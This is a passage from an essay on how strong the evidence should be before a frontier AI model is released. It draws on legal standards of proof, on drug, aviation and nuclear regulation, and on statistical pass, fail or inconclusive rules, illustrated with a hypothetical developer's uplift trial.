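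*Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court in *Addington* should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the weaker standard violates patients' liberty, hurts their health and undermines public safety. The justices, however, thought that leaving a seriously ill person untreated could be about as bad as committing a healthy one, and they worried that the state could never meet the criminal standard. Under the formula, that difficulty matters only because people who need treatment would go without it. Critics who say that a risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000 amounts to a ban on advanced AI likewise have to show that a ban would do more harm than it prevents.

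Taken literally, the formula would set a separate standard for each case. Murder would require more certainty than shoplifting if a wrongful conviction were worse, relative to a wrongful acquittal, for murder. Criminal courts instead use one standard, and *Comprehension of Sure as the description of the Criminal Standard of Proof* (2025) recommends always telling jurors that it does not vary. AI developers also have a practical reason to fix their standards in advance. A launch team that has already seen a disappointing result has a strong incentive to conclude that false alarms are a serious problem. A policy could avoid this by setting a loss ratio for each category of harm before testing starts.

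The legal economist Louis Kaplow recommends expressing legal standards as likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. This separates the test result from what people believed beforehand. If Ashgrove's team had put the chance that the model was unsafe at 10% before the trial, or odds of 1 to 9, then meeting the limit for a 1:1,000 loss ratio would require a result at least 111 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. A 1:10 loss ratio would require a result only 1.1 times as likely. Ashgrove's actual result is slightly more likely from an unsafe model, so from that starting point it does not meet even the 1:10 limit.

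### Bare statistics

Two well-known puzzles suggest that evidence can meet the required probability and still not justify a verdict. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) discusses the first, in which a blue bus injures someone and the only evidence about its owner is that one company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. The probability that this company is responsible is well above 50%, but most people feel that it should not have to pay on that evidence alone. In the second, from L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue a spectator chosen at random, who has a 50.1% chance of being a gatecrasher. If they can win that case, they can win the same case against everyone there, including the 499 who paid.

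Some defenders of the formula reply that the statistic is not all the evidence, because an injured person who offers nothing but market share probably hasn't looked for a timetable or a witness, or has looked and didn't like what turned up. Making the largest company pay for every unidentified bus would also give its smaller rivals less reason to drive carefully. Other philosophers would add a requirement to the formula. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the problem is evidence that would have been the same whatever the truth was. A witness who saw the company's name would probably have reported a different name if the bus had belonged to someone else, but the market share would still be 80%.

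Ashgrove could produce a bare statistic of its own, for example that none of the last forty models of this size gave novices meaningful help. That record would be the same whether or not the new model is dangerous. The launch team could reasonably base a starting estimate on it, but they also need tests that a dangerous model would probably fail.

The puzzles have less force here than in court, though. Much of the discomfort comes from blaming a particular person or company for what others like them tend to do, and a launch decision doesn't blame anyone. Insurers, for example, set prices from group statistics. The puzzles support a requirement to test each model, but not abandoning the formula.

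### Many claims at once

Suppose a civil plaintiff must prove two independent claims, and the evidence makes each 70% likely. Each is more likely than not, so the plaintiff wins, although the probability that both are true is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Philosophers of law call this the *conjunction problem*. American criminal law guards against it by requiring both the overall finding of guilt and every element of the offence to meet the reasonable-doubt standard (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019).

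A safety case usually depends on many more than two claims. If it needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely, the probability that all ten hold is about 60%. To reach 90.9% overall, each claim would have to be about 99% likely.

However, independence is often a pessimistic assumption. If the same skilled team ran all the tests, the claims may tend to be true or false together, which makes the overall probability higher. For ten claims at 95%, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the claims are related. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue, more radically, that jurors don't multiply probabilities at all. Jurors compare the plaintiff's whole story with the defendant's, which also has several parts that could be false. This may describe jurors well, but it is little help to Ashgrove, because showing that "safe" explains the evidence better than "dangerous"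 does not show that the chance of danger is below 0.1%.

The criminal rule is the better one to copy. A reviewer should apply the standard to the final claim, that the model is safe enough, as well as to the steps that lead to it. Shared causes of error can also weaken a safety case. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three will fail together 0.1% of the time. But if the same trick can defeat all of them, that chance may be close to 10%.

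### Probability and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the *weight* of the evidence behind it, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose Ashgrove's red-teamers attack a filter 20 times and get through once, a rate of 5%. A success on the next attempt would nearly double the estimate, to 2 in 21. If they had got through 100 times in 2,000 attempts, also 5%, one more success would hardly change the estimate.

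The formula uses only P(unsafe), so it gives the same result for a 2% estimate based on a hunch as for a 2% estimate based on a year of trials. Defenders of decision theory reply that this is correct if someone must decide immediately, because the expected losses are the same. In their view, the weight of the evidence matters to the separate choice of whether to test further before deciding.

That reply assumes that the person making the estimate is honest and has no control over how much evidence there is. A developer largely controls the amount of evidence, because it can stop after a few easy tests. The legal scholar Dale Nance, in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), treats adequate weight as a separate requirement, which the parties must meet before anyone asks whether the probability is high enough. A frontier safety policy could do the same by specifying the size and difficulty of the trials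 in advance. A model with a low estimated risk but too little testing would then get an inconclusive verdict instead of a pass.

### What does not carry over from trials

A criminal court decides whether somebody did something in the past, while a deployment decision concerns future harm. The justices in *Addington* relied on this difference when they described the criminal standard as suited to "specific, knowable facts", and psychiatric diagnosis as a matter of interpretation and impressions. Ashgrove's trial can establish what its volunteers did, but not how people will use the model after its release. New ways of prompting the model could make it more dangerous without any change to the model.

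Courts and regulators also make decisions for different purposes. Kaplow (2015) treats the burden of proof for regulating proposed conduct separately from the burden for rules that shape how people behave beforehand. A court that rules on a past act cannot undo it, but its standard of proof affects whether other people risk doing the same. A regulator deciding on a release can still prevent the harm, so it should focus mostly on the consequences of that release. Incentives still matter, as they did for chemical companies deciding whether to pay for tests.

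In an ordinary civil suit, the two parties who share the risk of error are both in court, but most people whom Ashgrove's model might harm will have no part in the decision. The model also should not get the benefit of the doubt that a criminal defendant gets. The criminal standard protects the accused because a wrongful conviction would take away their liberty and good name, and a model has no comparable claim to protection.

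Courts also have to reach a final decision. A trial normally ends in one of two verdicts, though Scottish juries long had a third, and reopening a conviction is difficult. Ashgrove can release its model to a few customers, watch how they use it and reverse its decision. The *Addington* justices accepted a lower standard partly because doctors and relatives would have continuing chances to correct a mistaken commitment. A company that runs a model only on its own servers has similar chances to correct a mistaken release, provided that it monitors the model and would notice misuse in time. These chances lower L_clearance, but the company loses them if it publishes the weights.

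A standard that looks strict for one release may be loose for an industry. If developers make fifty independent releases in a year, each with a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is unsafe. If the chance for each release is 9.1%, at least one unsafe release is almost certain.

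## How drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators set the bar

Fifty releases a year is few compared with the tens of millions of hours that airlines fly. With so many hours, aviation regulators have to set the limit on risk per flight hour very low to keep the total risk tolerable, although no test could measure a risk that small. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty measuring the risk of reactor accidents. Drug regulators have an easier job because companies can test a drug on the kind of people who will take it.

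### Drugs and "substantial evidence"

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until it convinces the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. To show that the drug works, the company needs "substantial evidence". The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, quotes the legal definition: evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. Such an investigation normally has a comparison group, a plan of analysis and precautions against bias, such as assigning patients to groups at random. Congress specified the kind of evidence and the people who must find it convincing, but did not set a required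 probability that the drug works. Every drug has adverse effects, so the FDA judges safety by weighing risks against benefits, and it may want a larger and more certain benefit from a riskier drug.

For decades the FDA usually expected two trials before approving a drug. Prasad and Makary (2026) explain the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 0.06% chance (0.025 × 0.025) of passing two.

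How much a second trial adds depends on what share of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. After one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. After two trials, 81 working drugs pass, along with probably no more than one useless drug. If 500 of the drugs worked, fewer than 3% of the successes after one trial would be false, and a second trial would add much less.

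Since 1997 the law has let FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease or from similar drugs. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, then two of the agency's most senior officials, announced that one trial would be the default. They argued that biologists now understand much better how drugs work, that a second trial may cost $30 million to $150 million, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

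Both officials had left their posts by the time FDA published its draft guidance in June. The draft keeps the legal standard, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the draft may shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The draft also warns that the usual 2.5% limit may be too lax for a single trial of a drug that seemed unlikely to work.

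A second trial guards against flaws in the first as well as against luck. FDA notes in the draft that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because the same hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. Prasad and Makary reply that several trials can all mislead if each compares the drug with an outdated treatment. That is true, but it supports designing the second trial differently more than it supports leaving it out.

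### Between approval and refusal

If FDA won't approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a *complete response letter*, which lists the deficiencies and, where possible, recommends ways to fix them. The company can resubmit, withdraw and apply again later, or ask for a hearing. Under the regulations in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, FDA can refuse a drug because tests show that it is unsafe, because tests do not show that it is safe, or because there is too little information to tell. Only the first is a fail, and the other two are inconclusive verdicts. The drug stays off the market in all three cases, but the company learns what is missing. FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) replaced the earlier "approvable" and "not approvable" letters with the complete response letter.

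FDA can also let a drug go on sale before trials have shown that it benefits patients. Under *accelerated approval*, which began in 1992, a drug for a serious condition can qualify by improving a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit.

The best-known failure of this arrangement is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data showed slower mental decline at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one voted "uncertain". In June 2021 FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, because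 the drug cleared amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The advisers had not considered the plaques as a surrogate endpoint. In effect, FDA had replaced the claim that the drug slows decline with the weaker claim that it removes plaques and is therefore reasonably likely to slow decline.

Biogen had until 2030 to finish the confirmatory trial, which was supposed to settle whether aducanumab helps patients. The company gave up the drug and ended the trial early, without settling that question, and the approval was no longer in effect by November 2024, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs.

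*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found problems with only three of the 24 accelerated approvals it examined, one of them aducanumab's. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) reports that FDA approved all three drugs despite concerns from its own reviewers or its advisers, but followed a consistent approach for the other 21.

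Late trials are a more common problem. In an earlier review, HHS OIG counted 278 accelerated approvals through 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial had missed its original completion date, and four were five to almost twelve years late. Another study, described by HCPLive, found that 54 of 100 confirmatory trials completed or due before September 2021 were late.

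Many drugs also fail to show a benefit that patients would notice. Advisory Board (2024) summarises a study of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better with only 20 of them. The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29, so at least nine received it without such evidence. Of the other 17, ten had left the market and seven were still being tested in trials.

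Waiting for better evidence would also have harmed some patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of accelerated approval on about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Early access gave them about 76,000 additional years of life in total, but three approvals accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. About 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that later lost approval. The additional spending was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per additional year of life.

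A company has less reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly once its drug is on sale. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Congress responded by giving FDA more power to ensure that these trials are under way before approval and by requiring companies to report progress every six months. There is some evidence that this will help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials that began before approval finished sooner, though companies may also start trials early for the drugs they trust most.

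### Aircraft and one failure in a billion hours

An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets the safety rules before the FAA will certify it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the chance of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Regulators based this limit on the accident record. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided that rate among them, so the limit applies to each type of failure, and the whole aircraft may fail more often.

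Two papers from 1993 showed that testing cannot establish such a low rate for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Observing that one failure would still give testers only a rough estimate of the rate.

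Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because rare bugs take far longer to find than common ones. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They projected that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

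Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test record can prove. If a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, and nobody had any prior opinion about its reliability, they put the probability that it will survive another *t* hours at

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

The probability is one half when *t* equals *t₀*, so a thousand clean hours give an even chance of another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. An even chance of a billion more clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing. Anyone who is confident after less testing must already have been confident for reasons other than the test.

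Aviation regulators get those reasons from rules about design and process. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, so critical systems have backups, and engineers analyse how each fault could spread. Software developers follow the DO-178C standard, which requires more checks for software whose failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, they must trace the code back to its requirements, show that their tests exercise every decision in the code, and have other people verify much of the work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about how a program was developed, because its writers did not trust the available methods.

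Good process makes failure less likely, but nobody knows by how much. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that, twenty years after their first paper, the industry still had little hard evidence that its recommended practices work. They thought regulators should either admit their confidence was limited or openly accept a less strict target. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But aircraft have safeguards that most software lacks, including trained pilots, a long service record and investigators who examine serious accidents.

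### The Boeing 737 MAX

The rules for catastrophic failures apply only if somebody recognises that a failure would be catastrophic. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, mainly because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That rating let them design MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time. They later made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds.

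In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything itself and the manufacturers' engineers know their designs best. But an international panel that reviewed the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, to assess it independently. Boeing's employees rated how severe an MCAS failure would be, and that rating determined how much evidence the system needed,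 so they in effect chose the standard of proof for their own system.

The FAA made a second mistake after the first crash. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. The FAA could still ground the aircraft or order changes after certifying it, but its officials had to decide that the evidence was strong enough.

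### Nuclear plants and "reasonably practicable"

British law requires the operator of a nuclear plant to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, a standard engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, the court interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

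The words "grossly disproportionate" make the duty stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, safety officials suggested that a safety measure could be required even if it cost up to ten times its benefits where the risk to the public was high, but only up to about twice where the risk was low. Suppose a new valve costs £30 million and would prevent harm worth £10 million. The valve would fail an ordinary comparison but would be required under a factor of ten.

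The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) combines this duty with numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to show that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower limit the duty still applies, but inspectors will not usually press for further reductions. Inspectors use the numbers to decide where to concentrate, but the risk estimates come from engineering models because meltdowns are too rare for their frequency to be measured directly.

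ONR can also assess a reactor design before anyone applies to build it. In December 2011 it gave interim design acceptance to the UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, with 31 issues still open, and to Westinghouse's AP1000 with 51. It had found both designs broadly acceptable, but would not allow construction of the parts important to nuclear safety until the companies had resolved these issues. The EPR gained full acceptance a year later, and the AP1000 in 2017, after Westinghouse had paused its work for several years.

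Some of the EPR's issues concerned the computers that would shut the reactor down in an emergency. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the design required a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion times it was needed, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B. Regulators had worried about the design's dependence on computers, and the companies added a backup that does not use them. The conditional approval of aducanumab let patients take the drug while its main question was still open. Interim acceptance was much safer, because nobody lived near a working EPR while the issues on ONR's list were being settled.

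| | Drugs (US) | Aircraft (US) | Nuclear plants (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | The design meets the safety rules | Risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Burden of proof | Drug company | Manufacturer | Designer or operator |
| Standard | "Substantial evidence": by custom two trials, but one plus confirmatory evidence in the 2026 draft | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic type of failure, supported by design and process rules | Below 1 in 10,000 per year, and further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth |
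| Outcomes other than a plain pass | Complete response letter, or accelerated approval with a duty to confirm | No certificate, or a certificate followed by compulsory fixes | Refusal, or interim acceptance with listed issues |
| Default while questions remain | No sale after a letter; sale under accelerated approval | No certificate at first; after certification, flights continue unless the FAA acts | No safety-related nuclear construction |
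| Case | Aducanumab | Boeing 737 MAX | UK EPR |

### Which supports frontier AI has

AI developers have plenty of data on everyday failures, because they can record what happens when millions of people use their models, but very little on catastrophes. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds.

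A record of earlier safe models helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a method will succeed next time if it has succeeded in all of its *n* past uses. For someone who starts with no prior opinion, that chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If Ashgrove's forty earlier models of this size were all harmless, the new one has a 41/42, or 97.6%, chance of being harmless by this formula. That would satisfy a director who thinks a false clearance is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not one who thinks it is a thousand times as bad. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when the company built it to be more capable.

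AI developers have one advantage over Butler and Finelli's testers: they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, faster than people would use it. Cheap computing has already made long simulated tests feasible for other software, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that the main doubt is then whether the test can be trusted. A million simulated requests from novices would be weak evidence about real attackers if the simulation left out what attackers do.

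Drugs and aircraft also change slowly. A pill's chemical formula stays the same after its trials, and a manufacturer needs approval for a significant change to a certified aircraft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' behaviour can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Ashgrove could freeze the version it tested and treat every update as a new design, but the tools that customers connect to the model could still change.

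Independent inspection is the easiest of these supports to build, though AI developers have little of it so far. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and so have an interest in more auditing, but the gap they describe is real. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. The highest level, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

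The FAA missed the danger of MCAS even though it had legal powers that no AI auditor has. An AI inspectorate would need enough expert staff to check a developer's estimate of how severe each failure would be, because that estimate determines how much evidence the developer has to produce.

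## Turning test results into pass, fail or inconclusive

Even when people agree how severe a failure would be, they can read the same test result differently. In Ashgrove's trial, 12 of the 40 volunteers who used an ordinary web search completed the stand-in task (30%), compared with 16 of the 40 who used the model (40%). One director might conclude that the model made novices a third more successful, while another might think a gap of four people could easily be luck. Statisticians who test medicines settle such arguments by agreeing beforehand how big a difference would matter, then checking whether the data rule out a difference that big.

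### Comparing an interval with a margin

Before the trial, the developer sets a *harm margin*, the smallest rise in the success rate that it would count as meaningful help. Ashgrove chose 15 percentage points. After the trial, the developer calculates an interval for the model's effect, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is below the margin, fail if the whole interval is above it, and inconclusive if the interval includes it.

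Ashgrove's best estimate of the effect is 40% − 30%, or 10 points. If the success rates are p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, and each group has n people, the usual approximation for a 90% interval is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The square root is √[(0.3 × 0.7)/40 + (0.4 × 0.6)/40], or 0.106, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.174. The interval therefore runs from about −7 to +27 points, which includes 15, so the verdict is inconclusive. The model may have made the volunteers slightly worse at the task or nearly doubled their success rate.

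A 90% interval contains the true effect in about 90% of trials, lies entirely above it in about 5% and lies entirely below it in about 5%. A model whose true effect was exactly 15 points would therefore pass about 5% of the time, and a more helpful model would pass less often. The table shows the verdicts Ashgrove would have reached with other results, assuming that 12 of the 40 unaided volunteers succeeded each time.

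| Successes with the model, out of 40 | 90% interval for the effect, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −19.1 to +14.1 | Pass |
| 12 | −16.9 to +16.9 | Inconclusive |
| 16 (actual result) | −7.4 to +27.4 | Inconclusive |
| 24 | +12.6 to +47.4 | Inconclusive |
| 25 | +15.2 to +49.8 | Fail |

A conventional significance test checks only whether the data would be surprising if the model had no effect. Ashgrove's data would not be surprising, because luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. The company could truthfully report "no significant difference", and a hurried reader would take that as a pass. Small trials are especially likely to give this result, so a developer who wanted it could recruit ten volunteers instead of eighty. Under the interval rule, a smaller trial gives a wider interval and usually an inconclusive verdict.

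The two methods can also conflict in the other direction. If 24 of the aided volunteers had succeeded, the difference would have been highly significant, but the true effect could still have been below 15 points.

As with the loss ratio, Ashgrove has to set the margin before it sees the result. Otherwise it could turn this result into a pass by declaring that only a 30-point increase would be meaningful.

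### Non-inferiority trials

Drug researchers use the same rule in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* explains that a drug 90% as effective as its rival may be worth having if it is cheaper or less toxic. The European Medicines Agency recommends that researchers state the margin in the trial's protocol and require the whole of a 95% interval to lie on the acceptable side of that margin. They must justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and the agency offers no rule that fits every case. A draft guideline from the agency also covers non-inferiority of risk profiles, which is closer to Ashgrove's problem.

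An *equivalence trial* has a margin on each side. Makers of generic drugs use these trials to show that their product is neither much weaker nor much stronger than the original, typically with a 90% interval, according to *Through the looking glass*. Ashgrove needs only the upper margin, because a model that made novices worse at a weapons task would not be a safety concern.

A model can pass even if it gives some help. If Ashgrove's interval had run from +2 to +12 points, the trial would have shown that the model helps, but by less than the margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes the same oddity in medicine, where a drug can be demonstrably worse than its rival and still "noninferior", and warns that this makes the choice of margin important. Such results are rare because they require a very narrow interval, for which Ashgrove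 would have needed about 480 people per group.

Researchers often claim equivalence merely because an ordinary test found no significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review that found this error in 59 of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. Fixing a margin in advance doesn't always prevent unsupported claims. *Methodological standards in non-inferiority AIDS trials* identifies five trials whose researchers declared non-inferiority although the interval crossed their own margin. In one, the margin was 12 points and the interval reached 14.3. An AI developer's policy could prevent this by stating which verdict follows from which interval, so that nobody has to interpret a near miss under pressure.

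### How many volunteers a pass requires

Ashgrove's trial was too small to be likely to clear even a harmless model. Suppose the model had no effect and the true success rate was 30% in both groups. With 40 people in each group, the chance of a pass would be only about 43%. To raise it to 80%, Ashgrove would need

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.15² ≈ 116

people per group. The figure 1.645 comes from allowing a 5% chance of passing a model at the margin, and 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of passing a harmless one. Halving the margin would quadruple the number to about 460.

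A larger trial helps much less if the model does have some effect. If the true effect were 10 points, as the first trial suggests, Ashgrove would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of a pass, because the trial would have to distinguish 10 points from 15. An inconclusive verdict can therefore mean that the trial was small or that the model is close to the margin. Adding volunteers would soon resolve the first case, but the second might take thousands, and whether a trial that large is worthwhile depends on the alternatives.

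The probability that a model is unsafe after a pass differs from the 5% error rate because it also depends on what the team believed before the trial. Suppose the team gave a 10% chance that the model was exactly at the margin and a 90% chance that it was harmless, then ran the trial with 116 people per group, which gives a harmless model an 80% chance of passing. The probability that the model was unsafe and passed would be 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005, and the probability that it was harmless and passed would be 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. After a pass, the probability that the model is unsafe would be 0.005/0.725, or about 0.7%.

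That meets the 1% limit for a loss ratio of 1:100, but not the 0.1% limit for 1:1,000. To meet the stricter limit, Ashgrove would have to cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, which would take about 200 people per group. The usual 90% and 95% intervals are conventions from other fields, and a developer should choose its own level based on the losses at stake.

### Guard bands

Engineers who inspect manufactured goods face the same problem when a measurement falls close to a legal limit. Their main international guide is JCGM 106, published in 2012 by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. Suppose the limit for a contaminant in water is 10 micrograms per litre, and the instrument is accurate to within 2 micrograms per litre about 95% of the time. If the inspector accepts every reading up to 10, a sample whose true concentration is just over 10 has almost an even chance of acceptance.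 An inspector who wants more protection accepts only readings of 8 or less. The gap between 8 and 10 is a *guard band*, a safety margin based on the known uncertainty of the measurement.

The inspector can protect the water company from false alarms by adding a second guard band above the limit and rejecting only samples that read more than 12. Readings between 8 and 12 are then inconclusive, and someone has to decide what happens to the water. An inspector who uses only the lower guard band and rejects everything above 8 has in effect chosen to block the sale by default when a reading is inconclusive.

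In Ashgrove's trial, the guard band is about 17 points wide, which is more than the 15-point margin. The pass mark is therefore below zero, so the model would pass only if the aided group did slightly worse than the unaided group. This is why 12 successes in each group would still be inconclusive.

A guard band allows only for errors that somebody has estimated. Ashgrove's allows for luck in which volunteers succeeded, but not for volunteers trying less hard than a real attacker would. The company needs a further safety margin for that. If 20 points were the level of real concern, a harm margin of 15 would leave five points for such problems, though the choice of five would be a judgement.

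### Testing until the answer is clear

Ashgrove does not have to fix the number of volunteers in advance. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a *sequential test*, in which the tester reviews the evidence after every observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, which rises as the results look more like those of a harmful model. For error rates of 5%, the model fails if the ratio reaches 19 or more, passes if it falls to 1/19 or less, and is tested further if the ratio is in between.

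The limits follow from the error rates. Any set of results that reaches the upper limit of 19 is at least 19 times as likely with a harmful model as with a harmless one. If a harmful model fails 95% of the time, a harmless one can therefore fail at most 95%/19, or 5%, of the time. The same argument with the two models swapped gives the lower limit of 1/19.

As a simplified example, suppose Ashgrove already knew that 30% of unaided novices succeed. A harmless model would leave the rate at 30%, and a model at the margin would raise it to 45%. Each success with the model multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79. After 16 successes and 24 failures, the ratio is about 2. This slightly favours harm but is far from either limit, so Ashgrove should recruit more volunteers.

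Sequential testing usually needs fewer volunteers than a fixed trial. In this example, it would take between 50 and 60 on average to reach a verdict on a model that was harmless or exactly at the margin, compared with about 110 in a fixed trial with the same error rates. A model with an effect in between would take roughly 90 on average, and an unlucky run could take many more. A developer with a launch date therefore needs to set a maximum number of volunteers. If the ratio is still between the limits when the trial reaches that maximum, the verdict is inconclusive.

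The plan must include the stopping rule from the start. If Ashgrove ran an ordinary trial, disliked the verdict and kept adding volunteers until the 90% interval fell below the margin, its chance of passing a harmful model would be higher than 5%, because each new check would be another chance for the model to pass by luck.

### Verdicts on published uplift trials

Few developers report their trials in a form that allows this kind of verdict, but some researchers do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and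 76 to use the web alone. The participants worked without instruction on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The table applies Ashgrove's 15-point margin to their 95% intervals. Hong and colleagues did not set a margin themselves.

| Outcome | Effect of the models, in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
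|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to +6.9 | Pass |
| Cell culture | +13.6 | −1.8 to +28.1 | Inconclusive |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 | −14.9 to +9.2 | Pass |
| Virus production | +6.3 | −5.2 to +17.8 | Inconclusive |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 | −5.6 to +13.4 | Pass |

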